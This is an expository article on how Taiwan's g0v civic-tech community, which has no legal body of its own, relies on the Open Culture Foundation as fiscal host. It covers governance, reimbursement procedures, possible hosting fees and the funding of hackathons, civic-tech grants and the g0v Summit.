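# The Open Culture Foundation and Taiwan's g0v community: hosting, money and projects

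## Why a community without a legal body needed a foundation

g0v (pronounced "gov-zero") is a civic-tech community in Taiwan whose volunteers decide for themselves what to work on and build it together. A working group called the Jothon (揪松團) organizes the community's hackathons, open one-day gatherings that take place about every two months, and raises funds for them. The Open Culture Foundation (OCF) is the legal person in the arrangement: it can hold a bank account, sign a contract and employ someone, and g0v cannot.

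Civic tech means software, data and online methods that citizens build to inform, watch or take part in government. In much of its early work, g0v turned official websites or documents into something people could search and read. A community can do this work without a company or association behind it, but it usually needs one to receive grants and donations.

### How g0v began

In October 2012 four developers entered Yahoo's Open Hack Day, a 24-hour programming contest. The government had just said in an advertisement that its plan for the economy was too complicated to explain. Annoyed by this, the four dropped their shopping project and built a website that showed the national budget as a graphic. It won NT$50,000. This account comes from *零時政府的第一年* ("The first year of g0v") (Tang 2013), the participants' own chronicle, which Audrey Tang, a programmer in the community and later Taiwan's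 digital minister, drafted with others. One of the four, CL Kao, registered the domain g0v.tw. Taiwanese government addresses end in gov.tw, so changing the "o" in a ministry's address to a zero could lead to a citizens' version of its site.

Money was hardly a problem at the start. The four spent the prize on a hackathon, and when registrations exceeded the first venue's capacity, a laboratory director at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, offered to lend them a hall. On 1 December 2012 participants filled its 80 places and presented projects on parliament, public tenders, weather, electricity and health care. The next event, in January 2013, ran in three cities at once with about a hundred people on site. By 21 December 2013 the community had held seven events.

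The participants gave their community no office-holders. They wrote on an early web page, *關於我們* ("About us"), that g0v had no person in charge and no spokesperson. Each project discussed and decided its own affairs, and its results did not belong to g0v. Participants used an online voting system, Liquid Feedback, for questions that affected the shared platform. Wu Tai-hui (吳泰輝), another of the four prize-winners, said at a developers' conference in spring 2013 that projects help one another horizontally and that nobody represents g0v. The community has since made a joke of the word in a slogan that people should not ask why nobody is doing something, because they are the "nobody".

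Journalists found this hard to work with. Late in 2013, a g0v site for watching parliamentary video attracted the mainstream press, but reporters could not find anyone to interview before their deadlines. As Tang describes it, the community responded with a shared online document. Reporters wrote down their questions and deadlines, members of the relevant project replied, and others polished the text for publication.

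Open licences help make such a loose structure workable. Anyone may copy, change and republish the code and texts, so when a volunteer leaves, another can carry on without asking permission. The licences also served as a legal precaution. In January 2013 more than 30 people rebuilt the Ministry of Education's Chinese dictionary as a modern website, although the ministry forbade others to redistribute the content. The team relied on a provision of the copyright act that allows reasonable use of government material, and it kept the project non-commercial. It also gave up its own rights through CC0, a declaration that places a work in the public domain, so that the ministry could take over anything the volunteers had made. After some months the ministry accepted the claim of reasonable use. Until then, the volunteers had no organization of their own to handle a complaint on their behalf.

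The early web page also invited readers to donate towards a hackathon or support a particular project directly. Participants joked that g0v had no party, no faction and nothing to buy groceries with. But donations had to go into an account, and someone had to own it.

### What the missing legal body gives g0v, and what it costs

In *公民科技促進數位民主發展之資訊發展與推動*, 劉 and 姜 (2024) reported to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that g0v still had no legal body twelve years after its first hackathon. Wikimedia Taiwan carried out the study, which compares civic-tech communities in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. They write that a few g0v projects work with foundations or government and pay for development through non-profit programmes or donations, but that most contributors are unpaid volunteers. The chapter on g0v gives no headcount, so "most" is their informed judgement rather than a survey result.

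They see strengths in the arrangement. Because the community has many centres, one person's departure, or a political attack on one member, does not threaten the whole. People can take up new subjects without anyone's approval, which is how a community that began with government data came to work on fact-checking and later on generative AI. Volunteers also tend to trust each other's motives because they know nobody is there for the money.

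The same features also cause problems. Collective decisions take a long time, projects differ widely, and links between them are hard to maintain. Without pay or an organization to belong to, people drift away. Some projects end up with too few experienced members and with newcomers who feel little attachment, and the community suffers when a well-known participant stops contributing. Incorporation would not obviously solve these problems. Many registered associations also lose volunteers, and having a foundation keep the accounts does not speed up collective decisions.

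One difficulty on 劉 and 姜's list, unlike the others, follows from g0v's lack of a legal body. A government agency can hardly sign a contract with g0v as a whole or award it a tender, because g0v has no single contact or institution. 劉 and 姜 advise agencies to choose a suitable project and work closely with it on a small scale. This is sound advice about partners, but it leaves open who would sign the contract, because a project inside g0v usually isn't a legal person either.

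g0v could have registered. Others in the same circles intended to: Code for Tomorrow, a group that three people started in mid-2012 to train data specialists and build international links, planned from early on to become a formal foundation. For g0v the step would have carried a particular price. A registered body has a responsible person who signs on its behalf, and the Chinese term for that person, 負責人, is the very word that g0v's participants used when they wrote that they had none. Registration would have created a somebody.

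### The Open Culture Foundation

g0v was about eighteen months old when, in June 2014, several Taiwanese open-source communities set up OCF. Staff and helpers drafted its public descriptions in a shared document, the Open Culture Foundation's *OCF Description* (2015), which they went on editing until late 2016. They gave as the main purpose that an incorporated organization should help communities working on open-source software, open data and open government, and they glossed the last of these as civic tech. The foundation would lend communities the legal status they needed for events and take over administrative work, including separate accounts and payments. It would also advise companies, public agencies and other non-profits on open-source methods.

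It is less clear who founded OCF. The drafts credit communities and event organizations collectively, without listing them. One contributor, Aaron W., added a note that OCF extended an earlier organization, which he connected with the name Pofeng. Later profiles are no more specific. *Open Culture Foundation (OCF)*, a partner page by the internet censorship measurement project OONI, credits several members of Taiwan's open-source community. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital-rights groups, credits several open-tech communities.

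None of these accounts gives g0v a founding role. The two circles certainly overlapped. In August 2013, g0v participants gave seven talks at COSCUP, Taiwan's main open-source conference, and some of them probably helped when the same circles set up OCF ten months later. But this overlap is weaker evidence than a founders' list, and OCF was never a foundation for g0v alone.

In a leaflet for FOSDEM 2024, a European open-source conference, the Open Culture Foundation (OCF) said it served more than 30 communities. WordCamp Asia's *Open Culture Foundation*, a profile from the same year, gives the same figure. APC's profile, undated but online in April 2026, gives more than 40. The fuller descriptions count communities that OCF has supported "since 2014", so their totals may include groups that have since dissolved or moved on, and they do not show how many OCF was hosting at any one time.

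OCF also campaigns in its own name for open technology, digital rights and a say for civil society in how the internet is run. At COSCUP 2024 it hosted a series of sessions on open-source policy for the first time, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI and policy from the perspective of East Asia*, which also lists OCF and the Jothon as separate partners of the conference. Hung (2025) announced in *【網路自由小聚】2025.09.23 數位平台治理新架構* that OCF's chief executive, 李欣穎, was due to chair a panel on the regulation of online platforms in September 2025, with officials from two government bodies among the speakers.

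OCF's chief executive can take a public position on its behalf, but nobody can do so for g0v. When OCF argues for a policy on platforms, it speaks only for itself, and g0v participants are free to disagree. Outsiders may mistake OCF's views for g0v's, but not the reverse, because anyone looking for g0v's "organization" will find OCF first.

### What a fiscal host does: the case of vTaiwan

OCF acts as g0v's fiscal host, meaning a registered organization that holds money, signs contracts and keeps accounts for a group that has no legal status. The group still decides what to do, but the funder, the bank and the tax office deal with the host, which is responsible for what it signs.

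vTaiwan, a project in the g0v community, shows why a group would want one. vTaiwan described itself in 2024 as a civic-tech project that had begun in 2015 as a joint platform of government and citizens for adapting regulations to the digital age, and that volunteers had since taken over. It uses digital tools to help people deliberate on policy. At some point its volunteers looked into a grant from TWNIC, the Taiwan Network Information Center, which runs the registry for internet addresses ending in .tw.

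The volunteers went through the application form together. The applicant had to be a registered organization, and they noted that OCF was registered but vTaiwan was not. The form required the organization's seal, which in Taiwan serves many of the purposes of a signature, and financial statements for the past three years. It also asked for the organization's responsible person (負責人), who would have to sign a letter of guarantee. The volunteers could write the project's purpose, audience, outline and budget themselves.

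vTaiwan could supply the items on that list that concerned content, but OCF had to supply those that identified and bound the applicant. The volunteers could not have closed this gap quickly by registering a group of their own, because a new group would still have lacked three years of accounts. The letter of guarantee also shows that a host does more than lend its name, since TWNIC would have turned to OCF if the volunteers had lost interest halfway through.

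The budgets for such work can be small, but a funder that requires a registered applicant still requires one. vTaiwan, for example, budgeted NT$3,000 for the room, NT$1,000 for snacks and NT$3,000 for a speaker at each of five public meetups planned between autumn 2024 and mid-2025.

TWNIC's rules support the volunteers' main point. Its call for proposals for that year was open only to legally registered entities, such as companies, associations, non-profit organizations and research institutions, and set a deadline of 15 November (TWNIC, 2024). It is uncertain whether vTaiwan meant this round or another. It is also unknown whether OCF ever applied on vTaiwan's behalf, and there is no sign of an award.

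vTaiwan and TWNIC did work together. In September and October 2024, vTaiwan planned a joint public deliberation with TWNIC on Taiwan's draft basic law on artificial intelligence, to be held on the evening of 20 December. TWNIC was to provide the meeting room, equipment and online connection, and the planning notes mention no grant. A speaker's biography at COSCUP (2026) also dates vTaiwan's cooperation with TWNIC from 2024. vTaiwan could borrow a room without an official seal or accounts, so the cooperation is not evidence that the money was paid.

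The same question came up with a foreign funder. In March 2024 volunteers met the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British public body that supports democratic institutions abroad, to discuss funding for a trip to a civic-tech conference in London. The volunteers were asked whether vTaiwan was an independent legal person, and replied that it worked with OCF to handle funding (vTaiwan, 2024). WFD also suggested a separate contract under which it would pay the costs directly. By May, WFD's finance secretary was telling the travellers which taxi receipts to keep. A funder willing to pay for travel directly can do without a host, but TWNIC's form did not offer that option.

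## How the hosting works: money, staff and decisions

OCF's hosting arrangement is with the Jothon, because nobody can make an agreement on behalf of g0v as a whole. The Jothon's members keep their rules in a shared online document, *g0v 揪松團工作計畫與治理機制* ("Work plan and governance of the g0v Jothon"), whose latest dated entries are from December 2024. In it, they name OCF as their legal representative (法人代表). OCF represents the Jothon to banks, caterers and insurers, but not in public debate.

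OCF holds the money, and the Jothon decides how to spend it. The Jothon also chooses its staff, while OCF handles the employment paperwork. Most organizations give all these powers to one body, along with the power to speak for the group, which nobody holds in g0v.

### The administration centre

OCF's administration centre does this work for many communities. OCF's 2024 leaflet lists the centre's tasks as managing accounts, handling transactions, reporting, consulting, collecting data, organizing events and maintaining websites. The Jothon's own list consists of payments, the accounts for donations, hiring, and enrolling staff in insurance.

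OCF's early drafts included more services than either list. In 2015 and 2016 it also offered to protect communities' trademarks, to give foreign organizations someone to contact, and to provide a channel through which communities could pay for specific development or research work. The trademark offer could matter a good deal to a group without legal status, because the group cannot register its name itself, and whoever does register it has a say in who uses it. The Jothon does not mention trademarks among the things OCF handles for it.

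### From a gift to a reimbursed receipt

OCF runs three dedicated accounts (專戶) for the Jothon, one for recurring donations, one for the bimonthly hackathons and one for the civic-tech grants. A dedicated account is money that OCF holds and records separately for one community or purpose. It is unclear whether the three are separate bank accounts or separate headings in OCF's books, and whether the Jothon may move money between them.

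Suppose a supporter gives OCF NT$1,000 for the hackathons (the sums here are invented). The administration centre records the gift under the hackathon account. Before the next hackathon, the Jothon's members agree to buy lunch, and one of them orders food for NT$900. The volunteer pays and asks the caterer to put OCF's tax number (統一編號) on the receipt. This number identifies an organization on Taiwanese invoices and receipts, so the receipt names OCF as the buyer.

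The volunteer then sends the receipt to the administration centre and gets NT$900 back. The centre repays the actual cost (實報實銷), not a flat allowance, so NT$100 of the gift stays in the account, less any charges. Finally, the Jothon publishes the spending on its website, which has a page for hackathon transactions.

This procedure gives OCF an outside document for every payment, which it needs because its staff did not choose the lunch and were probably not there. But volunteers may have to pay first and wait to be reimbursed, and they may not get the money back if they forget to ask for the tax number.

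Participants planning events for g0v's tenth anniversary, which fell in 2022, discussed how to make the procedure work for several small activities at once. One of them, writing as "isabel", proposed that each activity's leader send claims to the Jothon's staff, who would pass them on to OCF. Each activity would have a spending cap, and its leader could draw an advance from the petty cash of the g0v Summit, the community's large conference. Another participant replied that they still had to clarify the procedure with the Summit's three co-chairs.

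The Jothon adds to supporters' gifts by selling merchandise, finding sponsors for hackathons and donating the surplus from its own separate projects to the community's account. It spends the money mostly on events, including food and printing, and on the online tools that participants share.

Outsiders can register to listen in on the Jothon's Tuesday meeting, read its task board and join its channel on Slack, the chat service g0v uses. The Jothon commits to publishing financial information on its website, but produces an annual impact report only if that year's finances allow.

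### Who decides

A committee of volunteers makes the Jothon's decisions. It had seven members in December 2023 and eight in spring 2026, according to the g0v Jothon (2026). An existing member invites a newcomer, who joins if two other members agree. The rules give the remaining members no veto. If a member takes no part for three months, the others ask whether that member wants to continue contributing. If not, the member leaves the committee.

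Neither donors nor g0v's participants elect the committee. The Jothon doesn't govern g0v; if it did, this would be a serious defect. Anyone who dislikes its decisions can start a project without its consent, and can also organize a hackathon. The Jothon writes that it hopes to hand the big hackathons back to the community. The committee controls only the money and staff that the Jothon has brought in, but this gives it considerable influence because g0v has few other shared funds.

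The rules list only four steps for spending decisions: propose, decide, carry out and close. They set no quorum, no majority and no amount above which more members must agree. They also have no procedure for removing an active member against their will. Such gaps are common in small groups whose members know each other well, and they rarely matter until members quarrel about money.

The committee forms a small personnel group to check whether a project needs a paid worker, estimate the budget and recruit. OCF then handles employment and insurance. By December 2024 the Jothon had few regular staff left, and it had suspended its weekly staff meeting that March. It listed three people who worked with it on particular projects: the hackathons, a handbook and school programme, and a hackathon about parliament. Two of the three also appear on its list of eleven former staff.

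The Jothon's authority also varies with the activity. It raises the money for the civic-tech grants and designs the selection process, according to its publicity for the 2019 round. The Summit has its own team. In its notice for that year's conference, g0v (2024) listed the Summit's preparatory team as the organizer, and the Jothon and OCF as supporting organizers alongside Wikimedia Taiwan and two technology companies.

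### Responsibility without choice

Legally, OCF has far more control over the money than the Jothon's rules suggest. Under OCF's charter, dated 7 April 2014, a board of five to 21 unpaid directors manages the foundation's assets and approves its programmes, budget and accounts. The board elects a chair, who represents OCF externally. OCF has to send Taipei City's Department of Cultural Affairs a plan and budget before each financial year, and a report and accounts afterwards. An accountant has to certify the accounts if OCF's income exceeds NT$10 million in a year.

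The charter has no separate category for money that OCF holds for a community, so OCF's directors are as responsible for the NT$900 lunch in the example as they are for OCF's own rent. Staff are a larger risk. The Jothon cannot sign an employment contract, and whoever does sign it would still owe the wages if the committee misjudged its budget and the donations ran out.

OCF must therefore be able to refuse spending that the committee approves. Its spending has to fit its purpose, the promotion of open culture, and its charter bars it from favouring any person or group outside that purpose. It also may not lend its assets to directors or other individuals, which may be one reason why the administration centre reimburses receipts instead of handing out cash. A hackathon fits the purpose, but if the committee voted to spend donations on a candidate's election campaign, OCF's directors could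 hardly justify the payment to the city by saying that someone else had decided on it. The Jothon's rules do not cover such a refusal, and it is not known whether one has ever occurred.

The Jothon has less protection in its dealings with OCF than OCF does. The 2014 charter gives communities no board seats and no vote. Six donors put up the NT$5 million endowment and appointed the first board, and each board appoints the next. The donors were Pofeng Lee, Mingzhe Lee, Yungyu Chen, Jimmy Huang, Charles Chuang and Hsinchan Chien. This list partly answers who founded OCF, which its public profiles leave vague. None of the six was on the Jothon's committee in December 2023.

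If OCF dissolved, any assets left after paying its debts would go to a Taiwanese non-profit chosen by the board, or to Taipei City if the board chose none. The charter does not entitle a community to the balance of its dedicated account, though a donor's stated purpose or a separate contract might give the Jothon a stronger claim.

In practice the Jothon relies on OCF's good faith and on its interest in keeping communities, since a host that regularly overruled them would soon lose them. That is probably enough to protect money for lunches and printing. It is a weaker safeguard if OCF gets into financial trouble, because its directors would then have to settle debts as well as protect a reputation.

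### People with two roles

The committee that decides how the Jothon spends its money overlaps with the OCF board, which is accountable for that money. Chia-liang Kao (高嘉良), the CL Kao who registered g0v's domain, was on the Jothon's committee list in December 2023, and his profile there describes him as a director of OCF.

This is usually useful. A director who has organized hackathons can explain to the board why a volunteer is claiming for eighty lunches, and a committee member who knows OCF's obligations can warn colleagues before they agree to something it cannot pay for. But the two bodies' interests diverge when they have to settle matters such as a fee, a refused claim or the terms on which the Jothon could leave, and Kao would then owe loyalty to both. He could not pass a decision alone, even on a board of the minimum size, and the charter forbids loans to directors. However, the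 charter has no rule on when a director should abstain, and the Jothon's rules have none for committee members.

The Jothon listed Isabel Hou (侯宜秀), a lawyer, as both a committee member and its legal adviser. In 2025, slides from Facing the Ocean, an international gathering of civic-tech communities, listed her as deputy minister of digital affairs. She may have left the committee by then; the 2026 description gives the number of members but doesn't name them. If she had stayed, the risk would have been that outsiders might mistake a government official's views for g0v's, or the reverse, which has little to do with OCF's accounts.

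The last of the four powers, speaking, came up in a public notice that the g0v Jothon posted on its website in about 2019. The Chinese version opens by saying that it concerns the employment relationship between the Jothon and a named staff member, but it doesn't give the terms of employment or mention OCF. The English version names the same person without mentioning employment.

The Jothon wrote that many projects and task forces had formed in the g0v community over seven years, and described itself as one of those task forces. It promised to respect the community's consensus that nobody represents g0v. It supported contributors who shared their experience of their own projects with the world and brought the contacts back to the community.

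The Jothon applied the rule to itself. It raises money under g0v's name and pays people to work on g0v's events, so outsiders could easily mistake its staff for g0v's representatives. The Jothon says its staff can speak about what they have worked on, as anyone else can, and that being paid gives them no extra standing.

### What OCF charges

No published fee or written agreement between OCF and the Jothon has been found. Fiscal hosts elsewhere often keep a percentage of the money they receive, commonly 10%, but this doesn't show what OCF does. The closest clue is in the Jothon's description of the grant scheme, where it says it looks for sponsors to cover advisers' fees, administrative charges (行政手續費) and the teams' prizes. It does not say who receives the administrative charges, which could go to OCF, a bank or a payment company.

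The open-source conference COSCUP offers a rough comparison. The Open Culture Foundation lists it among its community projects, next to the g0v hackathons and the fact-checking project Cofacts. OCF therefore probably hosts COSCUP, but the list does not show who holds the conference's money. COSCUP's running balance goes back to 2006, eight years before OCF existed, so someone else must have held the early surpluses.

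COSCUP publishes a summary of its accounts every year, with a line for "taxes and payment services" (稅費與金流服務費). In 2022 this was NT$466,062, about 12% of its NT$3,866,478 income (COSCUP, 2023). In 2023 it was NT$228,769, about 8.4% of income (COSCUP, 2024). The share was about 8.8% in 2024 (COSCUP, 2025) and about 8.3% in 2025, when the amount was NT$274,743.

The line can't consist only of a flat percentage fee on income, because its share of income changed. Its size relative to corporate sponsorship also changed, from 12.6% in 2022 to 9.5% in 2025. Taxes make up an unknown part of it. Ordinary payment charges have a separate line of only NT$11,282 in 2025, so the larger line must contain something else, possibly a host's fee. If COSCUP pays a host and records the whole fee on this line, the fee was at most about 8% of its income in 2025. These figures can't be applied to the Jothon, which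 may have different terms or pay nothing.

The yearly balances listed in the 2024 summary add up to NT$6,687,817, but the stated total is NT$6,806,648, which is NT$118,831 more. A later correction to an earlier year might explain the difference, but the summary doesn't include an explanation. Readers can find such a difference in the published figures, but only OCF has the access to its hosted communities' books needed to resolve it.

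### Whether g0v should have a legal body of its own

g0v's dependence on OCF is the best argument for incorporation. As a legal body, the community would have its own bank account and board, and another organization's insolvency could not affect its donations. It could also sign its own contracts with public agencies. 劉 and 姜 found that the agencies lacked such a contract partner, but do not conclude that g0v should register.

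OCF's charter shows roughly what registration would involve, at least for a foundation in Taipei under the 2014 rules. The founders needed NT$5 million, which they had to keep in reserve. The board has to meet at least twice a year and send its minutes to the city. It also has to approve a plan and budget a month before the year begins, which would be awkward for a community where people propose projects on the morning of a hackathon. The board must have a chair who represents the organization. An association might need less capital, but it would also need someone to sign on its behalf.

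The Jothon could also incorporate without the rest of g0v. This would avoid giving g0v a formal leader, though the Jothon might still be treated as one in practice. Ministries and journalists would see a registered Jothon with "g0v" in its name, a bank account and a chair as the organization they had been looking for. Its committee, which chooses its own members, would then have to spend much of its time explaining that it was not in charge. The current arrangement partly avoids this problem because receipts are issued in the name of OCF, which serves dozens of other communities.

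As long as OCF remains solvent and cooperative, the drawbacks of incorporating would outweigh the benefits for the community. A short published agreement could settle the questions that carry most of the risk: what OCF charges, when it may refuse a payment, how much notice either side must give, and where the remaining money goes if the Jothon leaves or OCF closes. The Jothon would still need another registered organization to receive that money.

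## Paying for the hackathons, the Summit and the grants

g0v's shared activities differ enormously in cost. In an undated prize application, probably from 2018, g0v participants put the hackathons at about US$6,000 a year, which they covered with crowdfunding and monthly gifts. The civic-tech grants, together with one and a half staff posts, took US$166,000 to US$250,000 a year from 2016 to 2018. Telecom, media and technology companies paid for these out of their social-responsibility budgets. The g0v Summit has to find its money afresh for each edition.

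The applicants promised to spend 80% of any prize money on the hackathons and the rest on running costs. This was sensible because 劉 and 姜 consider regular meetings in person the most important thing keeping g0v going, yet the hackathons, though the cheapest of the three activities, were the only one without large sponsors.

### The hackathons

The Jothon runs the hackathons, while OCF receives the donations and reimburses expenses. US$6,000 spread over six events a year is about US$1,000 each, or NT$30,000 at roughly 30 to one. An event for a hundred people can cost that little only if volunteers do much of the work and someone lends a hall.

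Some hackathons also have their own sponsors. In slides for an event in early 2025, g0v participants thanked chipmaker MediaTek's education foundation for the venue. The other sponsors were the Taiwan AI Academy Foundation, a workshop on responsible AI, and the law firm of Isabel Hou, who had been on the Jothon's committee list in December 2023.

GreenSofa, a Taiwanese group that raises money from web3 circles, meaning people who build services on blockchains, sponsored the next hackathon in May. The g0v Jothon's *20250525 g0v hackath67n Hackathon Sponsorship & Collaboration Document 黑客松贊助合作文件* (2025) sets out the plan. GreenSofa had committed to the event and was raising more money on Giveth, a donation platform that was then sharing out US$100,000 in matching funds among 128 projects. A project's share grew with the number of people who gave to it, so GreenSofa asked g0v's supporters for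 small gifts. It is unclear how much the campaign raised or how much GreenSofa paid.

The same document lists what the sponsorship was to cover. Three of the six items are for the event's planners, its staff and the people who archive the results. The other three are the venue, food and a little money to encourage projects on the day. Volunteers still do a great deal of the work, but the Jothon does not expect them to do all of it.

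For the 73rd hackathon, on 31 May 2026, the g0v Jothon offered 75 free places, and 62 people registered. Supporters could buy a NT$1,000 "incense money" ticket (香油票), named after the offerings worshippers leave at temples. The Jothon also gave donors the link for recurring gifts to its OCF account. The g0v Summit sponsored the event, which suggests that the large conference now helps fund the small hackathon, which runs on a monthly budget. The Jothon did not publish the amount.

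### The 2024 rescue campaign and the Taipei room

In 2024 the g0v Jothon began a campaign to rescue the hackathons, called 救松行動. It cut costs and asked more people to donate monthly, and by 18 November it had 85 recurring donors. It does not explain in its work plan what had gone wrong or which costs it cut.

The Jothon took on a larger commitment in March 2025, when it started using room 202 on the second floor of NPO Hub, a Taipei building that houses non-profit groups. It had kept an office there since September 2019. Other communities can apply to use the room for events on free software, open data and similar subjects. They must accept g0v's manifesto, and the Jothon hopes they will set aside some time to introduce g0v. The Jothon's booking form, *NPO Hub 二樓 202 室/廚房申請*, gives the room's capacity as about 40 people, but the Jothon's 2026 self-description gives it as 30.

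The g0v Jothon's planning note *20250315 Sat. 基地基礎松* (2025) lists the cost of the room as NT$36,000 a month, including an estimate for water and electricity, and other fixed costs as NT$39,000. The Jothon therefore needed NT$75,000 a month but was receiving NT$45,000. It calculated that it could cover the difference until the end of 2026, which would use up NT$660,000 over 22 months if its income stayed flat.

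If the 85 recurring donors accounted for the whole NT$45,000, they gave an average of about NT$530 each. The Jothon would then have needed 57 more people giving the same amount. That is a small number for a community that had claimed 3,000 people on Slack in its prize application, but most people who join a chat channel never donate.

The note sets out what the Jothon would do at each level of income:

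| Monthly income reached | Plan from 2027 |
|---|---|
| NT$75,000 | Keep room 202 |
| NT$70,000 | Rent a smaller office on the fourth floor for NT$17,400 to NT$19,400 a month |
| NT$63,000 | Keep a storage unit and one desk, pay for extra hours in shared rooms, and subsidize venues outside Taipei |
| NT$58,000 | Keep a storage unit and subsidize communities' venue hire at NT$800 an hour |
| NT$56,000 | Keep a storage unit and one desk, and pay for extra hours in shared rooms |
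| NT$45,000 or less | Keep only a storage unit |

Whether Room 202 is worth keeping depends on how much people use it. The room costs NT$432,000 a year. Renting a medium-sized room in the building at NT$1,400 an hour would cost about NT$297,000, based on the 53 events communities held in 2024 and the members' assumption that each took four hours. The extra money, roughly NT$135,000, pays for storage, a place to work, the freedom to meet without booking, and some free hours in the building's larger rooms, which the Jothon planned to use for the hackathons.

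The Jothon gave itself until October 2026 to reach NT$75,000, leaving November and December to move out if it failed. A draft appeal in the same note gives an earlier deadline of June 2026. The Jothon was still using the space for the hackathon at the end of May. It is not known whether it reached the target or renewed the lease.

### The civic-tech grants

Hackathons are better at starting projects than finishing them, so at the end of 2016 the Jothon launched the Civic Tech Prototype Grant to pay people to continue their projects after the event. It ran two rounds by the end of 2017 and one a year after that, for a total of four by 2019. OCF held the money, as it did for the hackathons.

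The g0v Jothon published the rules of the 2019 round in social media posts. Each chosen project received NT$300,000 to NT$500,000 for eight months' work, and partners offered a bonus of NT$100,000. Teams could use the money to build a prototype or maintain an existing project. The Jothon also found them advisers and civic groups to work with, and the *United Daily News*'s public-interest reporting project followed their progress.

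The main condition was that a team make its project open source, which limited what a sponsor could get for its money. If a telecom company paid for a tool, its competitors and critics could use it too.

Applicants chose from six themes: new media, open data, public services, open government, participation in society, and g0v's own infrastructure. The Jothon gave examples for each, including a tool to help disadvantaged people find benefits they might qualify for and a service to notify subscribers of new government announcements. Its example for open data was a shared platform for databases on the ties between politicians and businesses in different countries, even though the scheme relied on company money.

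Selection took almost four months and was largely public. A "wishing pool" opened on 1 November 2018, presumably for people to suggest projects they wanted built. Applicants posted their proposals publicly between 10 December and 13 January, and anyone could comment. The Jothon announced a shortlist on 1 February, the shortlisted teams submitted final versions two weeks later, and the winners were picked at a meeting on 23 February. It is unclear who attended. Public comments stayed open until 27 February, four days after the decision.

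The winners met for a workshop at the March hackathon, reported at another hackathon in July and presented their results in November. They set their own milestones and sent monthly reports, which the Jothon read to find out whether they needed help. This is light supervision for half a million dollars of a sponsor's money. It suits volunteers who discover halfway through that their original plan was wrong, but it gives the sponsor little protection against a team that loses interest.

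In their prize application, g0v participants noted a different weakness. Many people they had met through the grants could identify a problem in society but could not use technical tools to solve it. The participants concluded that they should do more to help these people, especially activists in non-profit groups.

### What happened after 2019

The Jothon records no grant round after the fourth and gives no reason for the gap. As far as is known, it has never announced the end of the grants, and in December 2024 it still listed them among its regular tasks. The most likely explanation is a loss of sponsors, because the prize application dates the company funding to 2016–2018 and neither the hackathon donations nor the Jothon's volunteers could have replaced it. Even the lower figure of US$166,000 is about 28 times the hackathons' annual budget.

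A similar programme returned for one year in 2024. The Jothon and its education project, Sch001, ran it for open-source AI in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. Brighter Capital sponsored it, according to COSCUP's *繁體中文 AI 開源實踐計畫成果分享* (2024), the announcement of a session where the teams presented their results. OCF co-organized it with the Frontier Foundation and the Taiwan National Treasure Foundation. The size of the sponsorship and the division of work among the three foundations are unknown. Any of the three, including OCF, may have handled the money.

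The programme supported six teams, which worked on legal advice, health information based on Taiwanese research, legislators' speeches, AI teaching, a site for comparing chatbots, and software that splits Taiwanese sentences into words and labels their grammar. The organizers spent most of the money on datasets because AI models go out of date quickly, while a good collection of text can be reused to train newer ones. The teams had released more than 238,000 entries by the time the Open Source Initiative reported on the session.

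The Jothon has also tried giving away very small sums. At the hackathon on 29 March 2025, according to g0v's *Generation Zero Vestment*, three people put up NT$25,000 and participants voted on how to divide it. They used quadratic voting, in which the points needed to vote for a project equal the square of the number of votes, so one vote takes one point, two take four and three take nine. Under the rules for a later round, each person had 99 points, enough to give one project nine votes (81 points) but not ten (100). The method favours projects with mild support from many people over those with strong support from a few.

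Each vote in March was worth NT$88. A "passport" to g0v's projects received NT$14,520, a Wikidata project NT$6,160 and vTaiwan NT$4,136. In May a single project on forecasting school enrolment received NT$10,000. These sums are enough for a domain name or a few meals. The entire March pool was a twelfth of the smallest grant in 2019.

The Jothon runs a separate incubation scheme for students through Sch001, with courses and mentors. The scheme had held five rounds by spring 2026, and g0v participants counted 87 proposals and 36 completed projects.

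### The Summit

Volunteers organized the first g0v Summit in late 2014, a few months after OCF's founding. OCF's role in it is unknown. They expected 750 people at the second Summit, in May 2016. Tickets cost NT$1,200, or NT$800 for people who could show that they had contributed to a g0v project. Even if all 750 had paid full price, ticket sales would have come to NT$900,000.

The volunteers therefore looked for corporate sponsors. In a call for sponsors, g0v (2016) told companies that their support would show their commitment to civic life and help them "shape an open corporate image". The Summit offered no exhibition stands, but sponsors above a certain level could hold an event with the community so that participants would get to know them. g0v volunteers also planned to get six check-in machines through OCF, as the student computing conference SITCON had done. That plan is the earliest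 sign of OCF's involvement in the Summit.

The g0v Summit (2018) organizers admitted that accepting speakers from 23 countries had left them short of money. While they looked for more money from companies, they sold donation tickets that came with a souvenir and a receipt for tax relief. A team of volunteers cannot issue such a receipt, so a registered organization, most likely OCF, must have done so.

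The Summit's finances recovered, and g0v participants recorded a combined surplus of $1,050,355, presumably in Taiwan dollars, after the 2018 and 2020 Summits. OCF was probably holding the money, since it was to handle claims on the Summit's petty cash for the tenth anniversary. The surplus would have covered the Taipei room's shortfall for almost three years, but how much of it remained by 2025 is unknown.

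The Summit was supposed to take place every two years, but the next one wasn't held until May 2024. g0v participants reported that this fifth Summit had more than 600 attendees and almost a hundred speakers. The attendance figure is consistent with the ticket page, which lists 632 of 800 places as filled (g0v Summit, 2024). More than 70 volunteers had spent a year preparing the event, almost entirely online. Besides OCF and the other supporting organizers, Academia Sinica's Information Law Center helped with the programme.

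The 2026 Summit began like any other g0v project, as a proposal to hackathon participants. Chiang (2025) presented it at the July 2025 hackathon in *2026 g0v 零時政府年會啟動提案 / g0v Summit 2026 Kickstart*. The Summit organizers named OCF, the Jothon and the Information Law Center as supporting organizers. They thanked a tea company, an association of IT managers, a research foundation, several technology firms and Taipei City's Department of Information Technology. Their sponsorship packages now included stands, which the 2016 team had refused to sell.

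The title "supporting organizer" is vague. Someone with legal status had to sign for the venue, but that may have been one of Academia Sinica's own centres, which was among the supporting organizers in 2026. The Summit has repeatedly met at the academy. The 2026 g0v Summit donation page does not name the recipient of the money. No financial accounts have been found for the 2024 or 2026 Summit, and no attendance figure has been found for 2026.

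### Money and independence

A community that watches the government has reason to be careful about taking its money. In their work for the Ministry of Digital Affairs, a likely funder, 劉 and 姜 say public agencies should support civic tech while respecting the communities' independence. They warn that such partnerships can collapse when political support disappears, and they recommend flexible measures of success because volunteers cannot promise a fixed output.

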